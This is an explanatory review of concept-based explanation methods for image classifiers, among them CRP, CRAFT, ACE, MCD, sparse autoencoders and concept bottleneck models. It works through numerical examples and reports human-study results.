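An LRP heatmap adds together the relevance that reached each pixel through every channel. If a pixel received +1 through the polyp channel and −1 through the healthy-lining channel, the heatmap would show nothing there. CRP separates the two by masking the backward pass. At the layer of interest, it sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the ones the user wants to follow:

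$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc}\, R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the set of channels to keep at layer $l$, and $\theta$ holds the conditions from the layers above, including the class. The symbol $\delta_{jc}$ equals 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise.

To follow the polyp channel in the example, CRP keeps its 6 and sets the other two channels' 2 and −2 to zero. The rest of the backward pass spreads the 6 over the pixels. This produces a concept-conditional heatmap, which shows where in the image the polyp channel's evidence for "abnormal" comes from. Its values add up to 6, the channel's contribution to the logit. The three channels' maps add up to the ordinary heatmap.

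Summing a channel's relevance over all pixels is useful because the colours in a heatmap can be misleading. In a photo of a dog, the relevance of an "eye" channel looked bright because it fell on a few pixels, but the relevance of a "fur" channel, spread thinly over the body, had a larger total.

Users can also set conditions at several layers to see what a concept is made of. In a photo of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, one deep channel seemed to stand for "animal on branch". Most of its relevance went to lower channels for wood and for bright feathers.

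Masking changes only the backward pass, so the network's prediction stays the same. A relevance of 6 is therefore a share of the existing logit. To find out what the network would predict without the channel, one has to switch the channel off and run the network again.

### Giving a channel a meaning

A relevance value for "channel 274" means nothing to a person until they know what channel 274 responds to. The usual way to find out, activation maximisation, is to look at the dataset images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximisation, which picks the images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction.

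A channel's activation and its relevance can differ because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. Suppose two channels feed a unit with weights of 1 and −1. An image with activations of 5 and 6 gives the unit −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Both channels are highly active, but neither has any influence through this unit, so neither gets any relevance from it. An image with activations of 3 and 1 gives the unit 2, so both channels can receive relevance, although their activations are lower.

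One channel of VGG-16, a standard photo classifier, shows how activation and relevance can differ. The images that activated it most were mainly of brightly coloured vehicles, along with bananas and artichokes, but it was most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. The channel seems to respond to coarse patterns, which the network uses mostly to recognise reptile skin. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the top alligator image, but ranked only 27th in relevance for the image that activated it most, an ambulance.

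That ranking uses relevance to judge relevance, so it can't show which set of images is better. But independent evidence indicates that relevance tracks what the network depends on. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 512 channels of a late VGG-16 layer one by one, starting with the most relevant, the network's confidence fell by an average of 85% after 14 channels and 95% after 20. When they started with the least relevant, its confidence stayed high until only a handful of channels were left.

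Relevance maximisation has its own bias towards images that the network classified with high confidence, because relevance scales with the logit. The researchers suggest looking at both sets of images.

Even good examples can mislead people, because a whole photograph contains many things besides the concept. CRP therefore crops each reference image to the area that can affect the channel's strongest unit and blacks out the parts with little relevance. The researchers say they needed this themselves, because in one set of images they noticed a red spot on a bird's head when the channel was responding to stripes on its breast.

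### A woodpecker, feature by feature

The main worked example in the CRP paper is a photo of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, which a network trained on 200 bird species identified correctly. An ordinary heatmap marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This explains little about the decision, because heatmaps for this network marked the head or upper body of almost every bird.

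CRP identified five highly relevant channels in one layer. From the reference images, the researchers named two of them "dots" and the others "red spot", "black eyes" and "elongated dots and stripes". The conditional heatmaps placed the dots on the bird's torso, the red spot and black eyes on its head, and the elongated dots on its wings. The summed maps showed that the dotted texture mattered most for the prediction. Someone who saw only the ordinary heatmap would probably have guessed that the head mattered most.

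They also drew a concept atlas, a picture that shows which concept is most relevant in each part of an image. They divided the image into patches of similar pixels and added up each channel's relevance within each patch. They then coloured each patch according to its most relevant channel and overlaid dots for the runner-up. In the flicker's atlas, "red spot" was the runner-up in part of the tail, where the network had picked up a strip of red feathers.

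Naming the channels was difficult, partly because reference images from the bird dataset often showed several birds of the same species, which share many features. Adding everyday photos made it easier to see that one channel stood for small dots and another for red spots. Some explanations still remained unclear. For a koala, the relevance of four of the five most relevant channels was on the face, and the researchers could not say with confidence what any of those four stood for.

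### Finding an artefact and switching it off

The strongest argument for starting from the network is that it can reveal concepts nobody would have thought to test. For one photo from VGG-16's "safe" (strongbox) class, the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a faint watermark. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the channels by their relevance within that band. The images that activated these channels most suggested only that they detected thin white strokes, such as whiskers and spider webs. The images in which the channels were most relevant mostly showed written characters, which pointed to the watermark.

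They then set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without it.

The researchers then looked for other classes in which one of the channels had high relevance. They found similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye, in photos of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. Deleting it would therefore remove a shortcut in some classes and useful evidence in others, so the researchers suggest correcting it class by class.

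Other networks depended more heavily on such cues. For a photo labelled "swimming trunks", the most relevant channels stood for skin, hair and water, and none seemed to represent the trunks. The network's confidence fell quickly when the skin channels were switched off.

A more worrying example is a network trained to classify skin lesions, which had learned to use the colourful plasters (band-aids) that appear in many of its training images. To measure the effect, the researchers took the activations that a plaster produces in a deep layer and copied them into the activations for 160 images without plasters. The score for an ordinary mole, a benign diagnosis, rose more than any other. When they replaced the plaster's activations with those of plain skin in 25 other images, the score for a mole fell. Some of these changes altered the diagnosis. This is better evidence than a relevance value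 alone, because it shows how the output changes when the concept is added or removed.

### A test with people

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps non-experts. They trained one VGG-16 network on photos in which only the images from 30 classes had a thick black border, so the border was a clue to the class. They trained a second network with the border on every image, which made it useless as a clue. In the images they later showed participants, cropping out the border lowered the first network's logit by 31% on average and changed the second's by less than 2%.

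The study recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 25 to each of five kinds of explanation. One of the methods, SHAP, estimates the importance of image regions by greying out combinations of them. Each person saw explanations for 14 images, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations on ten-point scales, which the paper converts to percentages.

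| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

People who saw CRP explanations did much better than the rest, even though they found the explanations the least clear. When the border did influence the classifier, they noticed 89% of the time. When it didn't, they still reported an influence 27% of the time, compared with 47% for people who saw Grad-CAM. People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but did little better than chance.

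The comparison between CRP and LRP is the most informative because the two methods calculate relevance in the same way. Splitting the heatmap by channel and adding examples came with a gain of 24 percentage points. However, the CRP explanations also included a suggested name for each concept, which software generated and the researchers corrected where necessary. A name that mentioned an edge or a frame could have revealed the answer, and the study can't separate the effect of the names from that of the maps and images.

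Participants also knew which artefact to look for, which makes the task much easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend further studies. Because they report choosing 25 people per group to make the differences in accuracy statistically significant, the size of the gap is more convincing than the p-values.

### How much there is to read

The participants saw only the four most relevant channels for each image, and a fuller explanation would include many more. In the late VGG-16 layer with 512 channels, an average of 58 channels were needed to account for 85% of the relevance in favour of a prediction, and 100 to account for 95%. About 300 channels played no part in a typical prediction.

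A group at the University of Bamberg ran into the same problem when they used CRP to explain why a network calls something a teapot and not a vase. In *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), they match each teapot photo with the vase photo that the network represents most similarly, and list the channels relevant to only one of the two. The median list had about 17 channels when they used those that made up the top quarter of the relevance, and about 100 when they used the bottom quarter.

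The paper presents this as a finding that highly relevant concepts lead to simpler explanations. This largely follows from arithmetic, since larger shares add up to a quarter of the total in fewer channels. But the lower figure is useful, because 17 unnamed channels are still a lot to interpret.

### Explaining detections and outlines

Many systems have to find objects as well as name them. A detector draws a box around each object, and a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Ordinary heatmaps are not much help here because they often look like the box or outline the network has already drawn.

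*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) adapted CRP to these tasks as L-CRP. The backward pass differs only in where it starts. For a detector, it starts from the class score of a single box. For a segmentation network, it starts from the class's scores at all the pixels the network assigned to that class, or at a smaller region such as the wheels of a bus.

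The box or outline also lets researchers measure how much a concept relies on the background. Dreyer and colleagues define a concept's context score as the fraction of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over many images. A score near 1 means the network uses the concept almost entirely to recognise the surroundings.

These scores led them to a detector that used dog features to find frisbees. When they edited the dog out of one photo, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels in photos with both a dog and a frisbee lowered the frisbee score by only about 6%, so the dependence was usually mild. Switching off "person" channels hurt surfboard detection more than switching off "surfboard" channels hurt person detection. That fits the training data, in which 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard.

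Dreyer and colleagues also compared several ways of ranking channels by switching the channels off in ranked order and measuring how far the output fell. Rankings by relevance clearly beat rankings by activation in all four networks. LRP's advantage over simpler gradient-based rankings was less consistent, since the best LRP variant won on both detectors but Grad-CAM won on one of the segmentation networks.

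### Typical and unusual predictions

CRP explains one prediction at a time, which can leave thousands of explanations, too many for a person to read. In 2024, members of the same group devised prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) to summarise them. For each prediction, PCX records the relevance of every channel in a layer as a list of numbers, which would be (6, 2, −2) in the endoscopy example. It then clusters the lists for all the training images. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts behind a class. A new prediction whose list is far from its nearest prototype counts as an outlier.

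In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied PCX to networks that analyse drone photos of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley. Grouping a car detector's predictions into four clusters separated white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry vehicles. The blurry group made up 11% of the training examples, and the detector made little use of the usual car concepts for it. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning the user whenever a new detection falls into this group.

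The paper also shows a detection that PCX flagged as an outlier. The most relevant concept was "white vehicle side windows", and its relevance was much higher than in the nearest prototype. The supposed car was a window on a roof. A rescue team could use a reliable warning like that, because the detector is fairly weak. Its F1 score for cars, which combines missed cars and false alarms, was 0.57 out of 1. But this is a single case, and the paper doesn't report how many mistakes PCX catches or how many correct detections it flags.

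The flood networks also show a practical drawback of building on LRP, which needs new rules for new kinds of layer. The segmentation network has layers that multiply one signal by another that acts as a gate, controlling how much of the first gets through. Heydari and colleagues had to decide how to divide relevance between the two, and gave all of it to the signal being gated, arguing that the gate's effect already shows up in that signal's strength. This choice is reasonable, but it is a convention, and a different one would give different heatmaps.

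### One channel, one concept

This approach treats each channel as one concept, an assumption that Achtibat and colleagues make for simplicity and say will not generally hold. The channel that responded to both cars and reptile skin is an exception, and several channels can also share a concept. Researchers disagree about whether single channels carry single concepts often enough for the method to work.

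CRP can follow a group of channels as easily as one, so in principle users could merge the channels that belong together, but it is hard to decide which ones do. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that looked redundant because they all responded to buttons and keys and had similar activations, yet their relevance differed between devices. For a photo of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either and mattered mainly for typewriters. Merging the four into a single "button" concept would have hidden the differences that the network used to tell the devices apart.

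## The case for discovering concepts from activations

TCAV can only test concepts that a user thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues point out in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) that there is no limit to the concepts a user could test, and that people may leave out the ones that matter. CRP treats each of the network's channels as a concept, which Vielhaben and colleagues regard as the most restrictive assumption a method can make. The last layer of many classifiers feeds into a weighted sum, which can use a mixture of channels as easily as a single one. If stripes always raise the same three channels together, the concept is the combination of those three channels.

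The alternative is to collect activations from many images, search them for recurring patterns, and only then ask what the patterns stand for.

### Cutting up the images

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments of similar pixels at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and clusters the segments by their activations. It then drops the outliers, treats each cluster as a concept, and uses the cluster's segments as the example images for TCAV.

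On the photo classifier Inception-V3, ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball". The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, the network chose the right class more than 80% of the time, so the concepts were often enough for a correct prediction even without a sensible arrangement.

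ACE segments images using only their pixels, so a segment may not match anything the network detects. Resizing a segment distorts its shape, and the plain colour that fills the space around it can affect the activations. ACE also provides no way to tell how much information the discarded segments held.

### Splitting activations into amounts and directions

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, a method that replaces clustering with a factorisation that can be run in reverse. To measure how much the concepts miss, ICE compresses the activations into amounts of a few concepts, rebuilds the activations from those amounts, and checks how much the network's predictions change.

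Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *CRAFT*. They collect images that the network assigned to a class, including misclassified ones, because they want to explain the network rather than the labels. They then take random crops of these images and enlarge the crops to the input size. Many networks are trained on crops, so crops should distort the activations less than padded segments do.

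Each crop produces a list of channel averages. With $n$ crops and $p$ channels, these lists form a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

The squared expression in double bars is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. $W$ holds the concept directions, each a fixed mixture of channels. $U$ holds the amount of each concept in each crop.

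Here is a tiny example with four crops from the class "chain saw", three channels and two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\\4&3&3\\2&3&6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The table on the left is $A$, with one row per crop. The rows of the last table are the two directions. Suppose the top one represents "saw blade" and the bottom one "tree trunk". The third crop then contains 2 units of blade and 1 of trunk, since 2 × (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). The middle channel is active for both concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would see a mix of blades and trunks.

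Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so concepts can only add to each other. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common alternative, allows subtraction, so it might describe an image crop as a lot of blade minus some sky. Zhang and colleagues found that PCA preserved the network's predictions slightly better than NMF, and clustering did worst. They still preferred NMF because people found its concepts easier to interpret.

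Software finds the two tables by fixing one while it solves for the other, then swapping their roles and repeating. The solution it reaches is good but not necessarily the best, and it is generally not unique. For a new image, the software keeps the directions fixed and finds the amounts that fit best. An image with activations (6, 4, 3) would get 3 units of blade and 1 of trunk.

### Going back a layer

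A classifier has to bring all the images of a class together by its last layer, so different concepts can blend near the output. When a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

Splitting concepts into sub-concepts seems to help a little. Fel and colleagues tested this with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. In one task, people saw five crops from the same class and had to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts were right 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Laypeople improved from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). In another task, people saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept.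 Both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

### How far a concept moves the output

A concept can appear in every crop and still have no effect on the prediction. To measure the effect, CRAFT turns the concepts down by random amounts and records what happens to the output. In each trial it draws a number between 0 and 1 for every concept, multiplies the concept's amount by that number, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

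$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the output, $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. The top line holds the other concepts still, measures how much the output varies as concept $i$ changes, and averages the result over many settings of the others. The bottom line is the output's total variance.

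Suppose the blade adds 6 to the "chain saw" logit at full strength and the trunk adds 2, so that $Y = 6M_1 + 2M_2$. A random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the blade accounts for a variance of 36/12 and the trunk for 4/12. Their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The blade's contribution is three times the trunk's, but its index is nine times as large because variance grows with the square of the effect. The indices would be the same if the trunk lowered the logit by 2, so a Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

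Sobol indices can capture interactions between concepts. If $Y = M_1 M_2$, so that neither concept has any effect without the other, each has an index of 4/7. The indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the concepts' joint effect.

Fel and colleagues prefer Sobol indices to TCAV scores because gradients in large networks are noisy, especially far from the output. When they removed concepts in order of importance, the logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

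### Drawing a map for each concept

To show where a concept is in an image, CRAFT must compute how much the amount of that concept would change if each pixel changed. Ordinary gradients cover the step from pixels to activations. The step from activations to amounts is harder because an iterative solver, rather than a simple formula, produces the amounts.

Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the solution, the amounts $u$ and the activations $a$ satisfy a set of conditions, $F(u, a) = 0$. If the activations change slightly, the amounts have to change in whatever way keeps $F$ at zero, which gives

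$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

If the blade is the only concept, with direction $w$ = (2, 1, 0), the best fit leaves a remainder at right angles to $w$, so $w \cdot (a - uw) = 0$ and $u = (2a_1 + a_2)/5$. Raising the first channel by 0.1 therefore raises the amount of blade by 0.04. With more concepts the calculation is longer, and further conditions keep the amounts from becoming negative. With the gradients of these amounts, Grad-CAM and most other heatmap methods can map a concept in the same way as a class.

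Fel and colleagues give the example of a photo of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in photos of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. The network had apparently mistaken the astronaut's suit for ski trousers.

### Whether people can predict the network

Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people understand a classifier. Participants studied images along with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for new images. The utility score is participants' average accuracy over three sessions divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

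In the first of three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves and had a bias for people to discover. In the second, it identified leaves using features that non-experts find hard to see. The third involved difficult cases in which it confused kit foxes with red foxes.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without the maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
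| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Saliency (plain pixel gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time by the last session, compared with 62.9% for people who saw no explanations. The maps seem to have helped, since the score was lower without them. For leaves, CRAFT was only slightly ahead of plain saliency maps. For foxes, no method beat the no-explanation baseline, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations scored below it. Discovered concepts seem most useful when a classifier depends on something simple that people haven't noticed.

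### Dividing the credit between concepts

Another way to measure importance starts with the whole set of concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) define a completeness score, $\eta$, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They keep only the concept scores, train a small network to turn them back into activations, and measure the classifier's accuracy on those activations. A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means that the classifier does no better than guessing.

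To divide this score among the concepts they use Shapley values, which game theorists developed to share out the winnings of a team. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time in a random order. A concept's Shapley value is the average increase in completeness when it joins:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

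Here $C$ is the set of all $m$ concepts and $S$ is the group that has already joined. The fraction is the probability that exactly this group comes before concept $c_i$.

Suppose "dots" alone gives a completeness of 0.5, "beak" alone gives 0.3 and both together give 0.9. Dots adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 0.55. Beak adds 0.3 or 0.4, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.9, the completeness of the pair. Shapley values always add up to the full score in this way. They are also equal for interchangeable concepts and zero for a concept that adds nothing to any combination. Yeh and colleagues call these values ConceptSHAP.

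The number of groups doubles with each added concept. One animal classifier had 53 concepts, which makes about nine quadrillion groups, so in practice software has to estimate the values from a sample.

Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that give high completeness, and encourage each concept to match a consistent set of image patches and differ from the other concepts. They tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People shown the example patches identified all five relevant shapes with their method, about 3.9 with PCA and 3 with a version of ACE. Only eight people judged each method, but the right answer was known, which is rare in this field.

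### Concepts with more than one direction

CRAFT gives each concept a single direction, so if a class's logit is a weighted sum of the activations, more of the concept always pushes that logit the same way. Vielhaben and colleagues let a concept occupy a subspace, such as a plane, because a concept can vary in more than one way, as tyres do in colour and size.

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) takes the activation vector at each position in an image's grid and expresses it as a mixture of as few other vectors as possible. Vectors in the same subspace can be built from each other, so MCD groups those that tend to appear in each other's mixtures. It then uses PCA to find the main directions in each group, and these directions define a concept. Any part of the activations that the concepts don't cover goes into a remainder.

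These parts add up exactly. If $\phi$ is the image's list of activations in the last layer and $w$ holds the weights for a class, then

$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_l \phi^l \cdot w = \sum_l r^l$$

where $\phi^l$ is the part of $\phi$ that belongs to concept $l$, and $r^l$ is that concept's contribution to the logit. Only the constant is missing.

Suppose "tyre" occupies the plane of the first two channels, and the weights for "police van" are (2, −1, 1). In an image with activations (3, 1, 2), the tyres contribute 6 − 1 = 5 to the "police van" score and the remainder contributes 2. In an image with activations (1, 3, 2), the tyres are equally strong but contribute 2 − 3 = −1. Both images contain tyres, but of kinds that affect the score differently, which a single direction for "tyre" could not represent.

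For a real photo of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues found that most of the logit came from two concepts, one they describe as windows with livery and the other as livery alone. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit only if a weighted sum follows the layer, which usually means the last layer. For earlier layers, they suggest approximating the rest of the network with a linear model.

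MCD's maps are blocky, and people find its concepts hard to tell apart. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore added the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects and their parts, to create HU-MCD. They cut 400 images per class into segments and run each one through the network, ignoring activations that come only from the area outside the segment. This avoids padding and resizing. The rest of the method follows MCD.

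A study with 41 participants compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted, alongside five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example segments. Participants had to pick the concept the region belonged to and mark which concepts they could recognise. Each person answered five questions per method.

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts |
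|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |

Guessing a concept would give a score of 20%, and the study excluded anyone who scored below that. HU-MCD's lead is large, but the test only measures whether examples of a concept look alike and differ from those of other concepts. It can't show that the network uses these concepts. HU-MCD's units suit people partly because SAM learned from outlines that people had drawn, which compromises the approach's original aim of letting the network define the concepts.

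In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026) use the network's activations to decide where to crop images, then apply non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). In a matching game with three options, 216 people scored 94.9% on concepts from this method and 69.3% on CRAFT's. Some of that gap is probably due to the number of concepts, because CRAFT's default of ten per class often produced near-duplicates, while the newer method merges similar concepts and drops incoherent ones.

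### Thousands of features at once

NMF usually describes a class with around ten concepts. A sparse autoencoder can find thousands, for all classes together. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list, in which nearly every number is zero. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) apply it to vision transformers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. For the activations $x$ of one image patch, the autoencoder computes

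$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the long list of features and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from it. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

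The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ makes the list sparser.

An autoencoder for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, has 24,576 features. One feature responds to the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. An auditor probably wouldn't think to test for either.

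Users can also test a feature by changing it. They convert the activations into features and record the part of the activations that the features fail to reconstruct. Then they change one feature, rebuild the activations, add back the missing part and run the rest of the model. Any change in the output must come from the edit. Stevens and colleagues report that editing features for bird markings changed the predicted species as they expected.

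Features as clear as the Brazil one may be unusual. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in several types of model. But *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that most features in vision models were hard to interpret or had little use for steering a model's output. It adds that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to find the concept a user wants.

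### Naming what turns up

The drawback of discovering concepts is that each one is a set of image patches, and someone still has to say what it represents. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. People were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that humans had labelled, so the patches did belong together. But when 30 people described each concept in one word, only 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters because a classifier that relies on faces could miss someone photographed from behind.

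Elisha and colleagues avoid this problem in ConEx by naming the concepts first. GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" and "yellow legs" for a green heron. GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches the images for these attributes. ConEx keeps a concept if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and passes a test of how well the outlines cover the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes.

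For each concept, ConEx builds a CAV from 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts. It then multiplies the concept's presence map by LRP relevance. To score the concept, it blacks out the region where the concept is strongest and measures the relative drop in the class probability:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{masked}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{original}}$ is the class probability for the untouched image and $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the probability with the concept blacked out. If blacking out the beak lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak scores 0.25. The final heatmap is the sum of the concept maps, weighted by these scores. For a whole class, ConEx averages the total relevance in each concept's map over the images.

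Elisha and colleagues ran a matching study like the one for HU-MCD. The 58 participants chose the right concept 72.1% of the time for ConEx, 58.5% for ACE and 34.3% for MCD. ACE scored much higher than in the HU-MCD study, so the percentages are only comparable within a study.

Because ConEx starts with names, it can only find concepts that the language model proposes, and it can miss the kinds of shortcut that an auditor most needs to find. A language model's description of a strongbox is unlikely to include the faint watermark that CRP uncovered. A background cue such as snow behind a wolf would probably fail the coverage test, since it lies outside the animal.

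## The case for building concepts into the classifier

TCAV, CRP and concept discovery all try to identify the concepts that an already trained network uses. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) prefer to train the network on the concepts, because a network trained only on labels may never have learned the ones a doctor cares about. When they fitted linear models to the activations of an ordinary x-ray classifier, the recovered concept values had an average correlation of 0.72 with radiologists' values, compared with 0.84 for a network trained on those concepts. Even if a direction in the activations predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change that concept alone, so a claim like "the narrow joint space led to this grade" is hard to test.

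Their alternative is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which has the concepts built in.

### Two networks in a row

A CBM has a concept network $g$, which turns an image $x$ into concept values $\hat c = g(x)$, and a much smaller label predictor $f$, which turns those values into a label. To build one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network and resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept. The training images need concept values as well as labels.

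"Concept Bottleneck Models" uses 36,369 knee x-rays as its main example. The label is the severity of osteoarthritis, from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists had scored the x-rays for severity and for all ten concepts.

Sequential training fits the concept network first and then fits the label predictor to its outputs. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

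$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ is the error in the label $y$ and $L_{C_j}$ is the error in concept $j$. A small $\lambda$ lets the concept values drift away from their labels when this improves the final prediction. A third option, independent training, fits the label predictor to the radiologists' concept values and only switches to predicted values when the model is in use.

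The bottleneck did not increase the error on the knee x-rays. The typical error was 0.42 grades for the sequential and joint CBMs and 0.44 for both the independent CBM and an ordinary network. On photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the joint CBM misclassified 19.9% and the ordinary network 17.5%. But when the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing, the ordinary network misclassified 63% and the CBMs 48% to 50%.

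### Contributions and corrections

If the label predictor is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution to a logit is its weight times its value:

$$\text{logit}_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,\hat c_j$$

The bird CBM works this way. The knee CBM's label predictor is a small non-linear network, so its concepts have no fixed weights.

Suppose a CBM classifies polyps as sessile serrated lesions or conventional polyps. It uses three concepts, and both constants $b_k$ are zero.

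| Concept | Value | Weight for "serrated" | Contribution | Weight for "conventional" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale surface | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Indistinct borders | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | −2 | −1.0 |
| Regular vessel network | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Total | | | 1.4 | | 2.5 |

The CBM predicts "conventional", almost entirely because of the vessel network. An endoscopist who sees no such network in the image can set that concept's value to 0. The logits then become 3.0 and −1.5, and the prediction changes to "serrated". Correcting a concept like this is called an intervention. None of the post-hoc methods offers such a direct way to correct a prediction.

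Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on the knee x-ray model by replacing its predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either one alone, but they did not test this with radiologists.

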